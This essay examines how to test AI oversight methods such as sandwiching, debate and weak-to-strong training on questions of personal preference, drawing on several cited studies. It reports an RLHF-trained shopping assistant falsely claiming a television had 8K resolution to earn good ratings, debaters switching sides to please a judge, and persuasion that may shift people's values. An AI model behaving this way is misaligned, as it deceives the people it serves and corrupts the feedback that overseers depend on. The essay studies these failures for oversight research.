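At each stage people could revise or keep their previous answer. They didn't have to use all the time allowed, so some "slow" judgments took only 30 seconds. The team collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, on 2,379 Fermi questions and 1,769 political statements. Half of the users answered five questions or fewer on each task. Most were volunteers interested in making better probability judgments, recruited through social media. The team had tried paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, but struggled to find an incentive that would keep them from answering 50 percent to everything or looking up the Fermi answers.

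Evans and colleagues then tested how well standard methods could predict a person's slow judgment. They measured mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the one the person gave, so lower is better. They repeated the test after removing most of the slow judgments from the training data, to imitate a project that could collect only a few.

| Mean squared error | Politifact, all data | Politifact, most slow judgments hidden | Fermi, all data | Fermi, most slow judgments hidden |
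|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50 percent | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Nearest neighbours (similar users) | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Neural network, steady change over time | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.141 |
| Bayesian regression on everyone's answers | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
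| Predict the truth with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Predict the typical answer, given the truth | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The last two rows are "clairvoyant" baselines that use the true answer, which is unavailable to the other methods. Predicting the truth with full confidence did far worse than always predicting 50 percent, because people are often unsure or wrong even after thinking. Among the other methods, the regression did best or nearly best throughout, although it used neither the wording of the question nor the identity of the person answering. On Politifact, its error was only about a tenth lower than that of always predicting 50 percent.

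Evans and colleagues blamed the data for much of this. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the team had hoped. People often started near 50 percent and became more confident, while those who were confident at the start rarely changed their estimates. The differences between people were also hard to distinguish from noise. When the team ranked users on half of their Fermi answers and checked the ranking on the other half, they couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds were equally accurate. And with fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the models couldn't learn which questions people would find hard.

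An experiment on preferences could also have the first two problems. If a few minutes' thought barely changes anyone's answer, there is almost no gap between first and considered answers for an oversight method to close. If people's considered answers don't differ in any stable way, the AI can do well by predicting the average person. But the lack of stable differences that Evans and colleagues found may be due in large part to their tasks, where everyone was trying to find the same true answer, whereas two people who think carefully about a trip can want different ones. Evans and colleagues suggest using tasks with a goal other than guessing the truth, such as reviewing a non-fiction book partly on what the reviewer personally learned from it. They also suggest tasks that need more thought and reward each extra bit of it, practice questions, more answers from each person, and richer responses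 than a single probability.

Ought had also tried a more personal task. The third part of the project asked machine-learning researchers "How useful is this paper for your research?" rather than whether a conference should accept it. To attract volunteers, Ought's data-collection site promised to recommend papers they might like. Too few took part, and the team abandoned the task, though they thought some version of it would be worth doing. This task comes closer to a considered preference than anything else in the project, because a researcher can guess from the abstract and change her mind after reading the paper, and a colleague can reasonably disagree with her. According to Ought's project page, predicting her answer means understanding both the paper and whether she prefers detailed proofs or verbal explanations. A new attempt should probably pay researchers for their time and ask about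 pairs of papers they might need to read anyway.

### Telling people what to want

Experimenters can avoid some of these difficulties by assigning the preference, as economists have done for decades. In the 1940s Edward Chamberlin ran markets in a Harvard classroom by giving each student a card showing either what an imaginary good was worth to them as a buyer or what it cost them as a seller. In *Experimental economics*, Vernon Smith (1976) gave the approach a theory, which he called induced value, and tied it to real rewards.

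Suppose a buyer's card is marked $3.00, and the experimenters will pay her the difference between $3.00 and what she spends. If she buys at $2.20, she earns 80 cents. She should accept any price below $3.00, whatever she thinks of the good, as long as she prefers more money to less. The experimenters know everyone's values because they printed the cards, so they can calculate the price that economic theory predicts and compare it with the price the market reaches. The payments can fail to control a player's values if they are too small to outweigh boredom, or if the player cares about what the others earn.

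*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used an assigned preference to compare two AI shopping assistants. Standard training on human feedback (RLHF) rewards an assistant for the rating it gets at the end of a conversation, before anyone knows how the purchase turned out. The paper's alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for the rating. Liang and colleagues trained the same small language model, Llama-3-8b, with each method, using another language model as the evaluator, and then tested both versions with people.

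The study had 200 online participants, 100 for each assistant, spread over ten shopping scenarios. Each participant saw a list of products with their features hidden and received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants could ask the chatbot about the required feature or the price. They then bought one product or nothing, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether their product met the requirement, while non-buyers learned nothing new. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

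Because the requirement was fixed, the experimenters could also calculate how well each person had done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price among all suitable products divided by the price the customer paid. In one of the paper's examples, the two televisions with the required 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one would score 1, and buying the more expensive one would score about 0.77.

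| | Trained on immediate feedback (RLHF) | Trained on simulated hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants received almost equal immediate ratings. Measured against the fixed requirement, one served its customers much worse, leaving them on average with less than if they had bought nothing. In the television example, the product data didn't specify the resolution of a third set, priced at $1,010. A model trained on immediate feedback claimed it had 8K resolution, and the simulated customer bought it.

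An assigned preference is best used as a control with a known answer. Before using hindsight ratings as a standard for people's own preferences, experimenters can check that the ratings match the known answer when the preference is assigned. They did in this study, although the experimenters made it easy by telling buyers outright whether the product met the requirement. An assigned preference can also help to locate a failure. If an oversight method can't get a participant the right trip when her instructions say "somewhere quiet, with a direct train", the problem is in how it handles facts or communicates with her. If it succeeds there but does badly when she chooses for herself, the experimenters can look for the problem in how she works out what she wants, or in the reference judgment.

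Even the known answer needs checking, because people don't always adopt the goal they are given. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), participants chose among three policy proposals while another person or OpenAI's o3 model tried to persuade them. In one experiment, the experimenters told participants what to value, such as liking safe AI and disliking fast development, and offered a $1 bonus for the best choice. In 182 of the 366 completed games, the participants' first choice, made before any persuasion, didn't match the assigned values, and the experimenters excluded those games. In another experiment, participants used their own values, which the experimenters inferred from a survey, and the first choice didn't match in 224 of 370 completed games. Assigning values gave a cleaner measure, but still meant excluding about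 half the games.

People can also interpret goals with trade-offs differently. When the 20 people in Zhang and colleagues' study chose for the described traveller, their individual choices matched the designed answer 76 percent of the time. Because they disagreed with one another, no fixed answer could have matched their choices more often. A single hard requirement, such as 8K resolution, avoids this problem but makes the described customer very simple.

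### What an assigned preference leaves out

A participant with an assigned preference doesn't have to work out what she wants. A shopper spending her own money might ask for an 8K television, and a good adviser might tell her that few films come in 8K and that the $1,010 set would suit her living room just as well. She might think it over, agree, and be pleased with the cheaper set for years. In Liang and colleagues' study, a participant who bought a set without 8K on that advice would have scored −1. The scoring counts any change to the requirement as an error, so an adviser can't get credit for helping someone see that she doesn't need what she asked for.

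Assigning people values also hides the danger that a persuader will change what they value, since nobody can score a shift in values that the experimenters have fixed. Moore and colleagues looked for such shifts by replaying each conversation to a simple program with fixed values and checking whether it would have made the persuader's preferred choice. When people used their own values, o3 persuaded them in 66 percent of games, but the program would have made that choice in only 12 percent. They suggest that the persuaders were changing what people valued. That may be so, but this gap of 54 points was only slightly larger than the 49-point gap with assigned values. Part of the gap arose because the program kept its first choice whenever two proposals were equally good, while people may have been happy to oblige the persuader. The inferred values could also be wrong. At most a few points of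 the gap are therefore evidence that values changed.

Because of these limits, assigned preferences work best as one arm of an experiment, alongside participants who choose for themselves between the same options.

### Running a pilot

A small pilot before the main study can show which decisions have a gap between first and considered answers. Suppose the target specification allows 20 minutes with a file and no discussion, and the team has 12 candidate pairs. The team recruits 120 people and gives each person eight pairs.

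1. Each person sees a one-line description of both options in a pair and has 20 seconds to choose. She does this for all eight pairs, without AI help.
2. For four pairs picked at random, she spends 20 minutes with the file and chooses again. These are her considered answers.
3. For the other four, she chooses again after a similar interval, from the same one-line descriptions. These retests show how often answers change without any new information.
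4. She says how much she would mind getting the other option in each pair and, for the pairs with a file, whether it told her anything that mattered.

Each pair then has 40 considered answers and 40 retests. The session takes about an hour and a half, so paying participants $15 an hour, the rate Moore and colleagues paid, would cost about $2,700. The files should contain the kind of information the AI will have in the main study, but the pilot should not include the oversight method. The team should also enforce a minimum reading time, because otherwise some people will finish in 30 seconds, as they could in the Oxford and Ought project.

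The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | Changed after reading | Changed on retest | Gap | Considered answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast or mountains | 14 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 25 points | 22 to 18 | Keep |
| Two novels | 13 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 5 points | 20 to 20 | Drop |
| Two televisions | 20 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 42.5 points | 38 to 2 | Drop |
| Trolley dilemma | 3 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 2.5 points | 28 to 12 | Drop |

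The retest counts against using the novels. A third of the readers changed their answer after reading something new, but nearly as many changed it in the retest, when they had nothing new to read. The televisions have the largest gap between first and considered answers, but almost everyone ends up choosing the same one, so the pair belongs in a factual experiment.

A pilot this size can detect only large gaps. For the trips, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 25-point gap runs from roughly 8 to 42 points. Picking the best-looking of 12 pairs also favours those whose measured gaps were inflated by chance, so the main study has to measure the gap again with new participants. A simple rule fixed in advance is enough for screening. A pair qualifies if the gap is at least 15 points, each option gets at least a fifth of the considered answers, and most people say they would mind getting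 the option they didn't choose.

The rule must exclude only decisions, not individual participants. If the team kept only the participants who changed their minds, a method that always recommended the opposite of the quick judgment would score 100 percent. Participants who still choose the coast after reading everything must stay in the study, because a good method should recommend the coast to them.

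## Adapting sandwiching, debate and weak-to-strong training to preference questions

Once a team has collected decisions on which people often change their minds, it can use those decisions to test an oversight method. Sandwiching, debate and weak-to-strong training all compare the method's result with a worse one and a better one. In a preference experiment, the worse result comes from people's quick judgments and the better one from their reference judgments, rather than from experts or an answer key as in a factual experiment.

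| | Weak end | Under test | Strong end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | The participant, alone and hurried | The participant with the AI's help | The participant under the conditions in the target specification |
| Debate | The participant, alone and hurried | The participant after two AIs have argued for different options | The participant under the conditions in the target specification |
| Weak-to-strong | A small model trained on quick judgments | A large model trained on the small model's labels | A large model trained on considered judgments |

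### Sandwiching with one person at both ends

Bowman and colleagues came close to this design in their timed reading task. Their overseers had a five-minute limit, which the people behind the published expert score did not have. The two groups differed mainly in how much time they had, not in training.

A preference experiment can apply the same idea to one person choosing between two trips:

1. She reads a one-line description of each trip and chooses within 20 seconds. This is her quick judgment.
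2. She spends ten minutes with the AI, following the oversight method, and chooses again. She also says how likely she is to make the same choice after reading the full file.
3. The next day she reads the file without the AI, for as long as the target specification allows, and makes her final choice. This is the reference judgment.
4. The experimenters count how often the choices from the first two steps match the reference judgment.

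In Cotra's original design, the non-experts may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. Similarly, the participant here cannot open the file until she has made her assisted choice. The AI is allowed to know what is in the file, because the method is meant to convey that knowledge to her. Bowman's team could show participants the right answer immediately afterwards, but nobody can do that here, so her forecast in step 2 tests whether she can tell a well-founded choice from a shaky one without feedback.

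The experimenters assign each participant at random to one of four arms:

| Arm | What happens between the quick and reference judgments | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Nothing | What people choose on reflection when no AI has advised them |
| Retest | She chooses again from the same one-line descriptions | How often answers change without any new information |
| Plain chat | Ten minutes with the AI, used however she likes | The value of ordinary help |
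| Oversight method | Ten minutes with the AI, following the procedure under test | The value of the procedure |

The experimenters also have the AI pick a trip for each participant from a short profile the participant wrote, without any conversation. The method succeeds if the assisted choices match the reference judgments more often than the quick choices do, and by a wider margin than plain chat achieves. If the AI's own picks match as often as the assisted choices, the participant's part in the procedure has not improved the results.

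Bowman's overseers found some techniques that could serve as the procedure. They found it useful to ask for specific facts before help with the whole question, because this kept them from settling early on a false answer. They also asked about each possible answer in a separate conversation, so that the model couldn't build on what it had already said. A participant could similarly ask about the coast in one conversation and the mountains in another, and choose without hearing a recommendation.

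### Why the participant is not an independent expert

In the medical example, the clinicians' verdict is independent because they take no part in the non-experts' conversations with the model, and nothing the model says can change which treatment works. A participant who makes both the assisted choice and the reference judgment remembers the first when she makes the second, and she may stick to it simply because she has already made it. She also remembers what the AI said, so if it praised the view from the mountain hotel, she may open the file looking for the view.

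A participant's blind spots can also remain when she has more time to think. A clinician can catch a lay person's mistakes because their training differs. But a participant who always underestimates how much she dislikes long train journeys may do so after two hours as well as after ten minutes. The oversight method then gets a perfect score for agreeing with her, and the error can't be detected from the data.

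Changing the order doesn't solve this. If she reads the file first, she already has her considered answer when the AI conversation begins, and the method only has to get her to repeat it. Bowman's team put the assisted questions first so that any skill people picked up would count against the method. They could use different questions for the unassisted part because the answer key covered them all. In a preference experiment, only the person who made the assisted choice can provide the reference judgment, and she has to judge the same pair of trips both times.

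A travel agent would be an independent expert, but has no better claim than the participant to know which trip she would enjoy.

The reading-only arm gives partial protection. Suppose 80 percent of the assisted choices match the reference judgments, which looks like a success. But 70 percent of the people in that arm end up choosing the mountains after reading the file, against 50 percent in the reading-only arm. Because the experimenters assigned people at random, the likely explanation is that the conversation changed the reference judgments as well as the assisted choices. (Whether it did so by informing people or by pushing them needs a separate check.)

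This comparison works only for groups. If half of each arm had chosen the mountains, the AI could still have sent the wrong people there. So the team needs to report both the match for each person and the split between the trips in each arm. The conversation can inflate the match. The split can reveal that inflation, but it cannot show whether any particular person got the right trip.

### Debate in front of the person who will take the trip

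A preference debate starts with the same quick judgment. The experimenters then assign one copy of a model to argue for the coast and another copy to argue for the mountains, so that neither side has the better debater. In each of perhaps three rounds, both copies write their arguments at the same time, and the participant can question them between rounds. She then chooses a trip and gives her reference judgment the next day.

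She should also say which AI gave her the most true and useful information, which is how the judge picks the winner in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. In a factual debate, the AI she picks should also be the one whose answer she accepts, because the debater defending the truth has the better case. In a preference debate, she may find the coast's advocate more honest and informative and still want to go to the mountains. If experimenters later trained the debaters to win her choice of trip, they would partly be rewarding whichever AI happened to be assigned the option she already liked.

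Irving and Askell's example of choosing between trips to Alaska and Bali is a preference debate in which the AIs know something about the judge's values. In one version, Alaska's advocate objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bali's advocate replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and wins because Alaska's advocate has no answer. In another version, the objection is that Bali is much too hot. Bali's advocate replies that the judge would rather be too hot than too cold. Alaska's advocate says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but loses when Bali's advocate points out that it is January. A larger tree of possible moves includes jet lag, cost and a work call at an awkward hour.

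These moves are of different kinds, and an experiment has to treat them differently:

| Move | Kind | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The passport won't arrive in time | Fact about the world | Anyone with the application date |
| Expedited service takes two weeks | Fact about the world | Anyone |
| It is January | Fact about the world | Anyone |
| Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer | Fact about the world, with a value in "pleasantly" | Anyone can check the temperature |
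| Bali is much too hot | Appeal to value, resting on a fact | Anyone can check the temperature, but only she can say what is "too" hot |
| She would rather be too hot than too cold | Fact about the person | Only she can |
| She hates jet lag | Fact about the person | Only she can |
| Jet-lag medication hasn't worked for her before | Fact about the person | She can, from memory |
| A drawback is insignificant beside the length of the trip | Appeal to value | Nobody can look it up |

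The passport debate consists entirely of facts about the world, so experimenters could score it with an ordinary answer key. The debate about heat ends with the date, which is also a fact, but the date matters only because of the earlier claim that she prefers heat to cold. If she loved snow instead, January would be a reason to choose Alaska.

She also knows more than the debaters about that claim, whereas Irving and Askell want debaters who know more than the judge. The AIs know more about passports, but she knows better whether she minds the heat. If an AI confidently tells her that she prefers hot places, she may accept it because she has no strong memory to the contrary. A simple precaution is to have each participant fill in a questionnaire on heat, crowds, walking and travel before the debate, and to give both AIs her answers. Two people who don't know the results can then sort the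 moves into the three kinds and mark every claim about her that her answers contradict.

The participant also needs a chance to correct the debaters during the debate. Irving and Askell tried an informal debate on theoretical computer science in which the lay judge picked the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected it. Irving and Askell fixed this in the next debate by letting the judge ask questions throughout. In a preference debate, the AI will often be the one that misunderstands, and only the participant can correct it.

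Appeals to value are harder to deal with, because banning them would leave out much of what a thoughtful friend would say, such as that one awkward phone call shouldn't decide a two-week holiday, while allowing them lets the AIs tell her what to care about. The team can learn how much these appeals matter by running two debate arms, one limited to facts and one unrestricted. If both match the reference judgments equally well, the appeals have added risk and no benefit.

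Experimenters can also test an assumption behind the holiday example. Irving and Askell argue that one debate between skilled opponents is evidence about all the debates they could have had. If the debater for Alaska chose the passport as the best objection to Bali and it failed, the other objections would probably have failed too. This inference is weaker when the judge is still working out what she wants. She might choose Bali after a debate about passports and Alaska after one about jet lag. Experimenters can test this by randomly assigning participants to debates that open with travel, weather or cost. If the opening changes how many people choose each trip, one debate is poor evidence about the others.

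### The arms of a debate study

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared six ways for a judge to reach an answer, using language models as judges on nine sets of questions with known answers. All six have a counterpart for preferences:

| Factual version | Preference version |
|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | The quick judgment |
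| The judge reads the source article and answers | The participant reads the file (the reference judgment) |
| Consultancy: one AI argues for an answer assigned at random | One AI argues for a trip assigned at random |
| Open consultancy: one AI argues for the answer it chose | One AI recommends the trip it predicts she would want |
| Debate: two AIs argue for assigned answers | Two AIs argue for assigned trips |
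| Open debate: one AI chooses its answer and another opposes it | One AI recommends a trip and another argues for the alternative |

Debate beat consultancy on every set of questions, but Kenton and colleagues think consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. When no article was hidden from the judge, debate gave little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. The more useful result came from the open versions, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. A lone adviser convinced the judge equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. With an opponent present, the judge was much better at rejecting a wrong choice and only slightly worse at accepting a right one.

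Open consultancy is also the arm that most resembles ordinary use of an AI adviser, so debate should have to beat it. Debate succeeds if participants' choices afterwards match their reference judgments more often than their quick choices did, and more often than choices made after a single AI's recommendation. The most informative cases are those in which the AI recommends a trip that the participant later rejects on reflection, because they show whether an opposing AI helps her reject the trip when she first has to choose.

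### What debate studies measure when people already have views

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates without an answer key. They began with 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four language models for their view of each question five times, then reworded it and asked again. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same after the rewording. The models then debated each other in front of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had instructions to stay objective.

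The researchers measured persuasion by how often each debater won, and converted the results into Elo ratings. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70 percent of the time. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the side they had taken when asked directly, but another model that compared individual arguments rated those for the opposite side clearer and more relevant. The researchers also described to each debater a judge whose views opposed its own, and asked which side it would like to defend. The debaters often switched to the judge's presumed side, but they switched sides far less when given no description of the judge.

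A preference experiment can use two of these findings directly. When debaters took turns, the one who spoke second had a large advantage in all but one pairing, so both should write at the same time and the experimenters should vary whose argument comes first on the page. The side-switching is a reason to check, in open debate, whether the AI recommends the trip that the participant's questionnaire supports or just the one she picked in her quick judgment. Tailoring advice to her tastes is useful, but a debater that repeats her first reaction gives her nothing new to consider.

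The win rates don't measure whether anyone made a better choice. The judge picked the same side of a given question about 85 percent of the time, whoever was arguing. It could have been resisting manipulation or ignoring good arguments. To find out which, experimenters would need a judge with a real stake in the decision and a reference judgment to compare with her choice.

Most researchers avoid the problem by choosing questions that have correct answers. Carro and colleagues did this in their October 2026 study of human and AI judges, although it ruled out many of the subjects on which people hold the strongest opinions. They think subjective questions would need a different experiment with different measures, such as bias and fairness, and they plan one for a separate paper.

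Some of their design still carries over. About half of their participants began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one, which let them count corrections and harmful changes separately. A preference study can balance its groups by quick judgment, with half initially preferring the coast and half the mountains, so that an AI that favours one trip can't be mistaken for one that helps people. Carro's team also gave each person only one debate, so that earlier debates couldn't affect later ones. In one arm, the debate was about one claim and people were then asked about a related one. They were right 58 percent of the time, which was not clearly better than guessing. A preference study could similarly hold a debate about two trips and then offer a different pair with the same trade-off between quiet and convenience. If the debate helped someone see what she values,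 it should also help her with the new pair.

Their best method for human judges, combining several people's votes weighted by confidence, does not carry over to preference questions. It raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Votes help with facts because people's separate mistakes partly cancel out. But if four strangers would rather go to the coast, that is hardly evidence that the participant's choice of the mountains is a mistake.

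Replacing the participants with language models would save money, but in the same study debate helped people and often failed to help AI judges. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 percent. Only Gemma's drop was outside the range of chance. A simulated participant would also have only the preferences that the experimenters wrote into its instructions, so the experiment would again use assigned preferences.

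The need for a reference judgment is even clearer when people have strong prior views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people and recruited 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, before and after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultation with one copy, which argued for the right answer half the time. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultations.

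| | Accuracy before (percent) | Accuracy after (percent) | Sessions in which the answer changed (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 24.1 |
| Debate, sceptics | 62.0 | 69.0 | 28.2 |
| One adviser, mainstream | 63.4 | 55.9 | 38.3 |
| One adviser, sceptics | 59.3 | 64.3 | 34.8 |

Without an answer key, only the last column would remain. It shows that a single adviser changed more answers than a debate did, and changed them about equally often in both groups. Readers could not tell that mainstream participants became less accurate while sceptics became more accurate. They also could not tell that when the adviser argued for a false answer to people who had started with the true one, only 49 percent were still right at the end. A preference study that counts changed minds likewise can't show whether the changes were improvements until it adds reference judgments.

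The comparison with prior beliefs has a limit, though. Rahman and colleagues treat a false belief about masks as something a good debate should overcome, but a participant's long-standing love of the sea may be the best available evidence about which trip she should take. A debate that talks her out of it has not obviously corrected an error.

### Weak-to-strong training on quick and considered choices

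In weak-to-strong training, the participants supply labels and never talk to an AI. The experiment tests whether a large model can learn what people want on reflection when its training labels come from their first reactions. The procedure follows Burns and colleagues, except that it uses two sets of human labels where they used one:

1. The experimenters collect quick choices from many people on many pairs of options, and considered choices on some of them. Each person also writes a short profile.
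2. They train a small model to predict the quick choices from the profiles and descriptions, and use it to label new cases.
3. They train a large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
4. They train another copy of the large model on considered choices. This is the ceiling.
5. They test all three models on considered choices from people and pairs that none of the models has seen.

The student succeeds if it predicts the considered choices better than the small model does. The ceiling result shows how much better the student could have done.

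Burns's team trained their small model on true labels, so it made mistakes only because of its limited ability. Here the small model is trained on people's quick choices, so its mistakes can also come from their haste. Training two extra models can separate these causes. A small model trained on considered choices shows the effect of size alone, and a large model trained directly on quick choices shows the effect of haste alone.

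The hope is that a large model has already learned a good deal about what people want. Burns and colleagues argue that weak labels may only need to draw out what a strong model learned earlier from vast amounts of text. For example, a model trained on many holiday reviews, including plenty that express regret, might predict that a traveller who picks the sea view will later complain about the nightclub below.

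The student model may learn the hurried answer instead of the considered one. Burns and colleagues found in early tests that students did better when their supervisor's mistakes were hard to imitate, and mistakes made in haste are probably easy to imitate. If most people pick whichever description mentions a sea view, a large model can learn that rule perfectly. Burns and colleagues also warned that future models may represent human behaviour well enough to copy human errors more readily than their students copied a small model's errors. A preference experiment would test this directly, since a model trained on human writing may have learned to predict both people's first answers and their later ones, and the labels reward the first answers.

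The confidence term that helped most on language benchmarks in weak-to-strong training could do harm on preference questions, because it lets the student keep its own predictions when they conflict with the weak labels. Those predictions may reflect what most people like, so the student could override the preferences of a participant with unusual tastes. The test results should therefore include a separate score for people whose considered choice differs from the majority's.

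Only one task in the 2023 experiment already used human preferences. It involved training reward models (models that predict which reply a person will prefer) for ChatGPT. Students usually closed about 10 percent of the gap between the small model and the ceiling, and almost never more than 20 percent. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because it had begun to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Training through a chain of middle-sized models, which helped with chess puzzles, made no difference. Burns and colleagues said in OpenAI's summary of the work that the confidence method did not work on this data either.

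These results are three years old, but the need to hold back test data still applies. The team checked its methods against the true labels many times during development, so it set aside its largest model and about half of its language tasks for a fair final test. A preference study has far fewer considered choices to spare. It should reserve some for the final test from the start, because repeated checking will gradually fit the method to the choices it is tested on.

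### Why matching annotators is not enough

Turning weak-to-strong training into an experiment on considered preferences takes more than replacing factual labels with human comparisons. The annotators who compare AI replies are usually judging them for someone else, under written guidelines, and never have to act on the reply they choose. Each comparison is also a single judgment, so the data don't show which choices the annotator would have changed after checking the facts or living with the result. A reward model that perfectly predicted the first ratings in Liang and colleagues' shopping study would not have predicted how far the ratings fell once customers knew what they had bought.

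*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even one set of preference labels is a poor guide to another. Le, Cao and colleagues trained weak-to-strong reward models on one dataset and tested them on others meant to measure the same quality. They used three datasets for helpfulness and three for harmlessness, with models of about 1 to 2 billion parameters supervising models of about 8 billion. One of the helpfulness datasets, UltraFeedback, consists of feedback from AI, so preference data need not record what people prefer.

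With the basic method, students came within about 1 percentage point of the ceiling on the dataset they trained on. On the other datasets they fell 6.4 points short, but only about 1.2 of those points came from the weak supervision. The rest remained even when the large model learned from the original labels, so most of the shortfall came from moving between datasets.

Le and colleagues reduced the problem with ANCHOR, which penalises the student when its internal representations of a reply move far from those of the original model. One student's lead over its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset rose from 1.5 to 8.2 points. But another student, from a different model family, still scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on that dataset. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to did not fix this.

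Part of this shortfall could reflect real differences in what annotators wanted. But the datasets also differ in their questions, their style of reply and their instructions to annotators, and Le's team could not separate these causes. The adapted design can separate them better because it uses the same people and the same pairs of trips for both sets of labels, and changes only the conditions under which people choose. If a model predicts quick choices well and considered choices badly, the difference in conditions is the likely reason, provided the retest shows that people weren't answering at random.

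Even a model that predicts considered choices well may have learned only what the average person wants. No participant can supply the thousands of labels that training needs, so the data must pool many people. A useful baseline is to predict the majority's considered choice for every pair. A student that cannot beat this baseline has learned only which trip is popular, not what the individual participant prefers. In the Oxford and Ought project, a method that ignored who was answering did about as well as any other.

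### People, labels and delay

| | Sandwiching | Debate | Weak-to-strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Each participant chooses for herself | Same, with more arms to fill | Many people supply labels and none oversees the AI |
| Quick judgments | One per person per decision | Same | Thousands |
| Reference judgments | One per person per decision | Same | Enough to train the ceiling, plus an untouched test set |
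| Delay | Every participant must come back | Every participant must come back | Once, while collecting the labels |
| AI | One that can hold a conversation | Two copies that can argue either side | Models that the team can train |
| Testing another method | Needs new participants | Needs new participants | Can reuse the labels |

The number of participants needed depends mostly on how large an improvement the team hopes to detect. Suppose assisted choices match the reference judgment 65 percent of the time in the plain-chat arm and 80 percent in the oversight arm. With one decision per person, the team needs about 140 participants in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the oversight arm reaches only 75 percent, the team needs about 330 in each arm. Testing debate raises the total further because a fair test needs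 an arm with a single adviser as well as one with an opponent, and perhaps another for a facts-only version.

Weak-to-strong training shifts the cost from people to labels. At $15 an hour, 10,000 quick choices of 20 seconds each cost about $830, while 2,000 considered choices with 20 minutes of reading each cost $10,000. Giving people two hours with the file would raise the second figure to $60,000. Having them take both trips would cost far more, probably putting a weak-to-strong study out of reach for most teams.

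A specification that asks people to wait a week adds little paid time to any of the designs, but in sandwiching and debate some participants will not return, and those who drop out may be the ones who cared least about the choice. Each new version of the oversight method also requires new people and another week's wait, because anyone who has already considered the two trips can no longer give a fresh quick judgment. In weak-to-strong training, the team waits once and can try dozens of methods on the same labels, though people's tastes and the trips themselves may have changed by the time the team finishes.

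A team with a small budget can therefore begin with sandwiching and add debate as another arm. The reading-only participants will have given both a quick and a considered answer to each question, with no AI involved. If 140 of them judge four pairs each, they will produce 560 matched answers, too few to train a large model but enough for a first test set.

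## Using the person's later judgment as the standard

In the designs so far, the participant gives her reference judgment after reading about two trips but before going on either. Experimenters can also send her on a trip and ask her afterwards. Her answer is then a *delayed judgment*, a reference judgment that a participant gives after time has passed or after she has seen the consequences. The procedure starts with a quick choice and an assisted choice, as in the sandwiching design, and then continues:

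1. The experimenters book the trip she picked with the AI's help, and she goes on it.
2. They wait a fixed time, the same for everyone.
3. They ask her again, in words they settled before the study began.

The scoring also stays the same, with the delayed judgment as the reference. In their shopping study, Liang and colleagues also asked people again after a purchase, but they assigned each customer a preference and told them how the purchase had turned out.

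### What to ask and how long to wait

| Question | Possible wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "How good was the weekend, from 0 to 100?" | She can enjoy one trip and still have preferred the other |
| Regret | "Do you wish you had gone to the coast instead?" | She has to imagine the coast |
| Fresh choice | "Knowing what you know now, which trip would you choose for that weekend?" | She may favour the trip she has already taken |

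The fresh choice works best as the main measure because it has the same form as the quick and assisted choices, so experimenters can count matches. The question should refer to the weekend that has passed, because if they ask which trip she would take next, she may pick the coast just for a change. Even so, her answer may lean toward the mountains because of status quo bias, which Xiao, Piara and colleagues describe in *Revisiting the status quo bias* as a general preference for sticking with a previously chosen option. Satisfaction is a useful second measure because it can show that she had a miserable time in the mountains even though she would choose them again.

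The wait has to be long enough for the consequences to appear but short enough for people to remember why they chose. Ideally it would also outlast any tendency to like a trip just because she chose it, but the evidence on how long that tendency lasts is inconsistent. *When Flexibility Is Stable* reviews two older experiments. In one, people's ratings shifted toward the books they had chosen, and the shift lasted at least 30 minutes. In the other, which used jobs, people regretted their choice after 4 minutes and favoured it after 15, and the effect had gone after 90. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports no remaining effect on ratings of faces after two weeks, but cites another study where such changes seemed to last more than two years.

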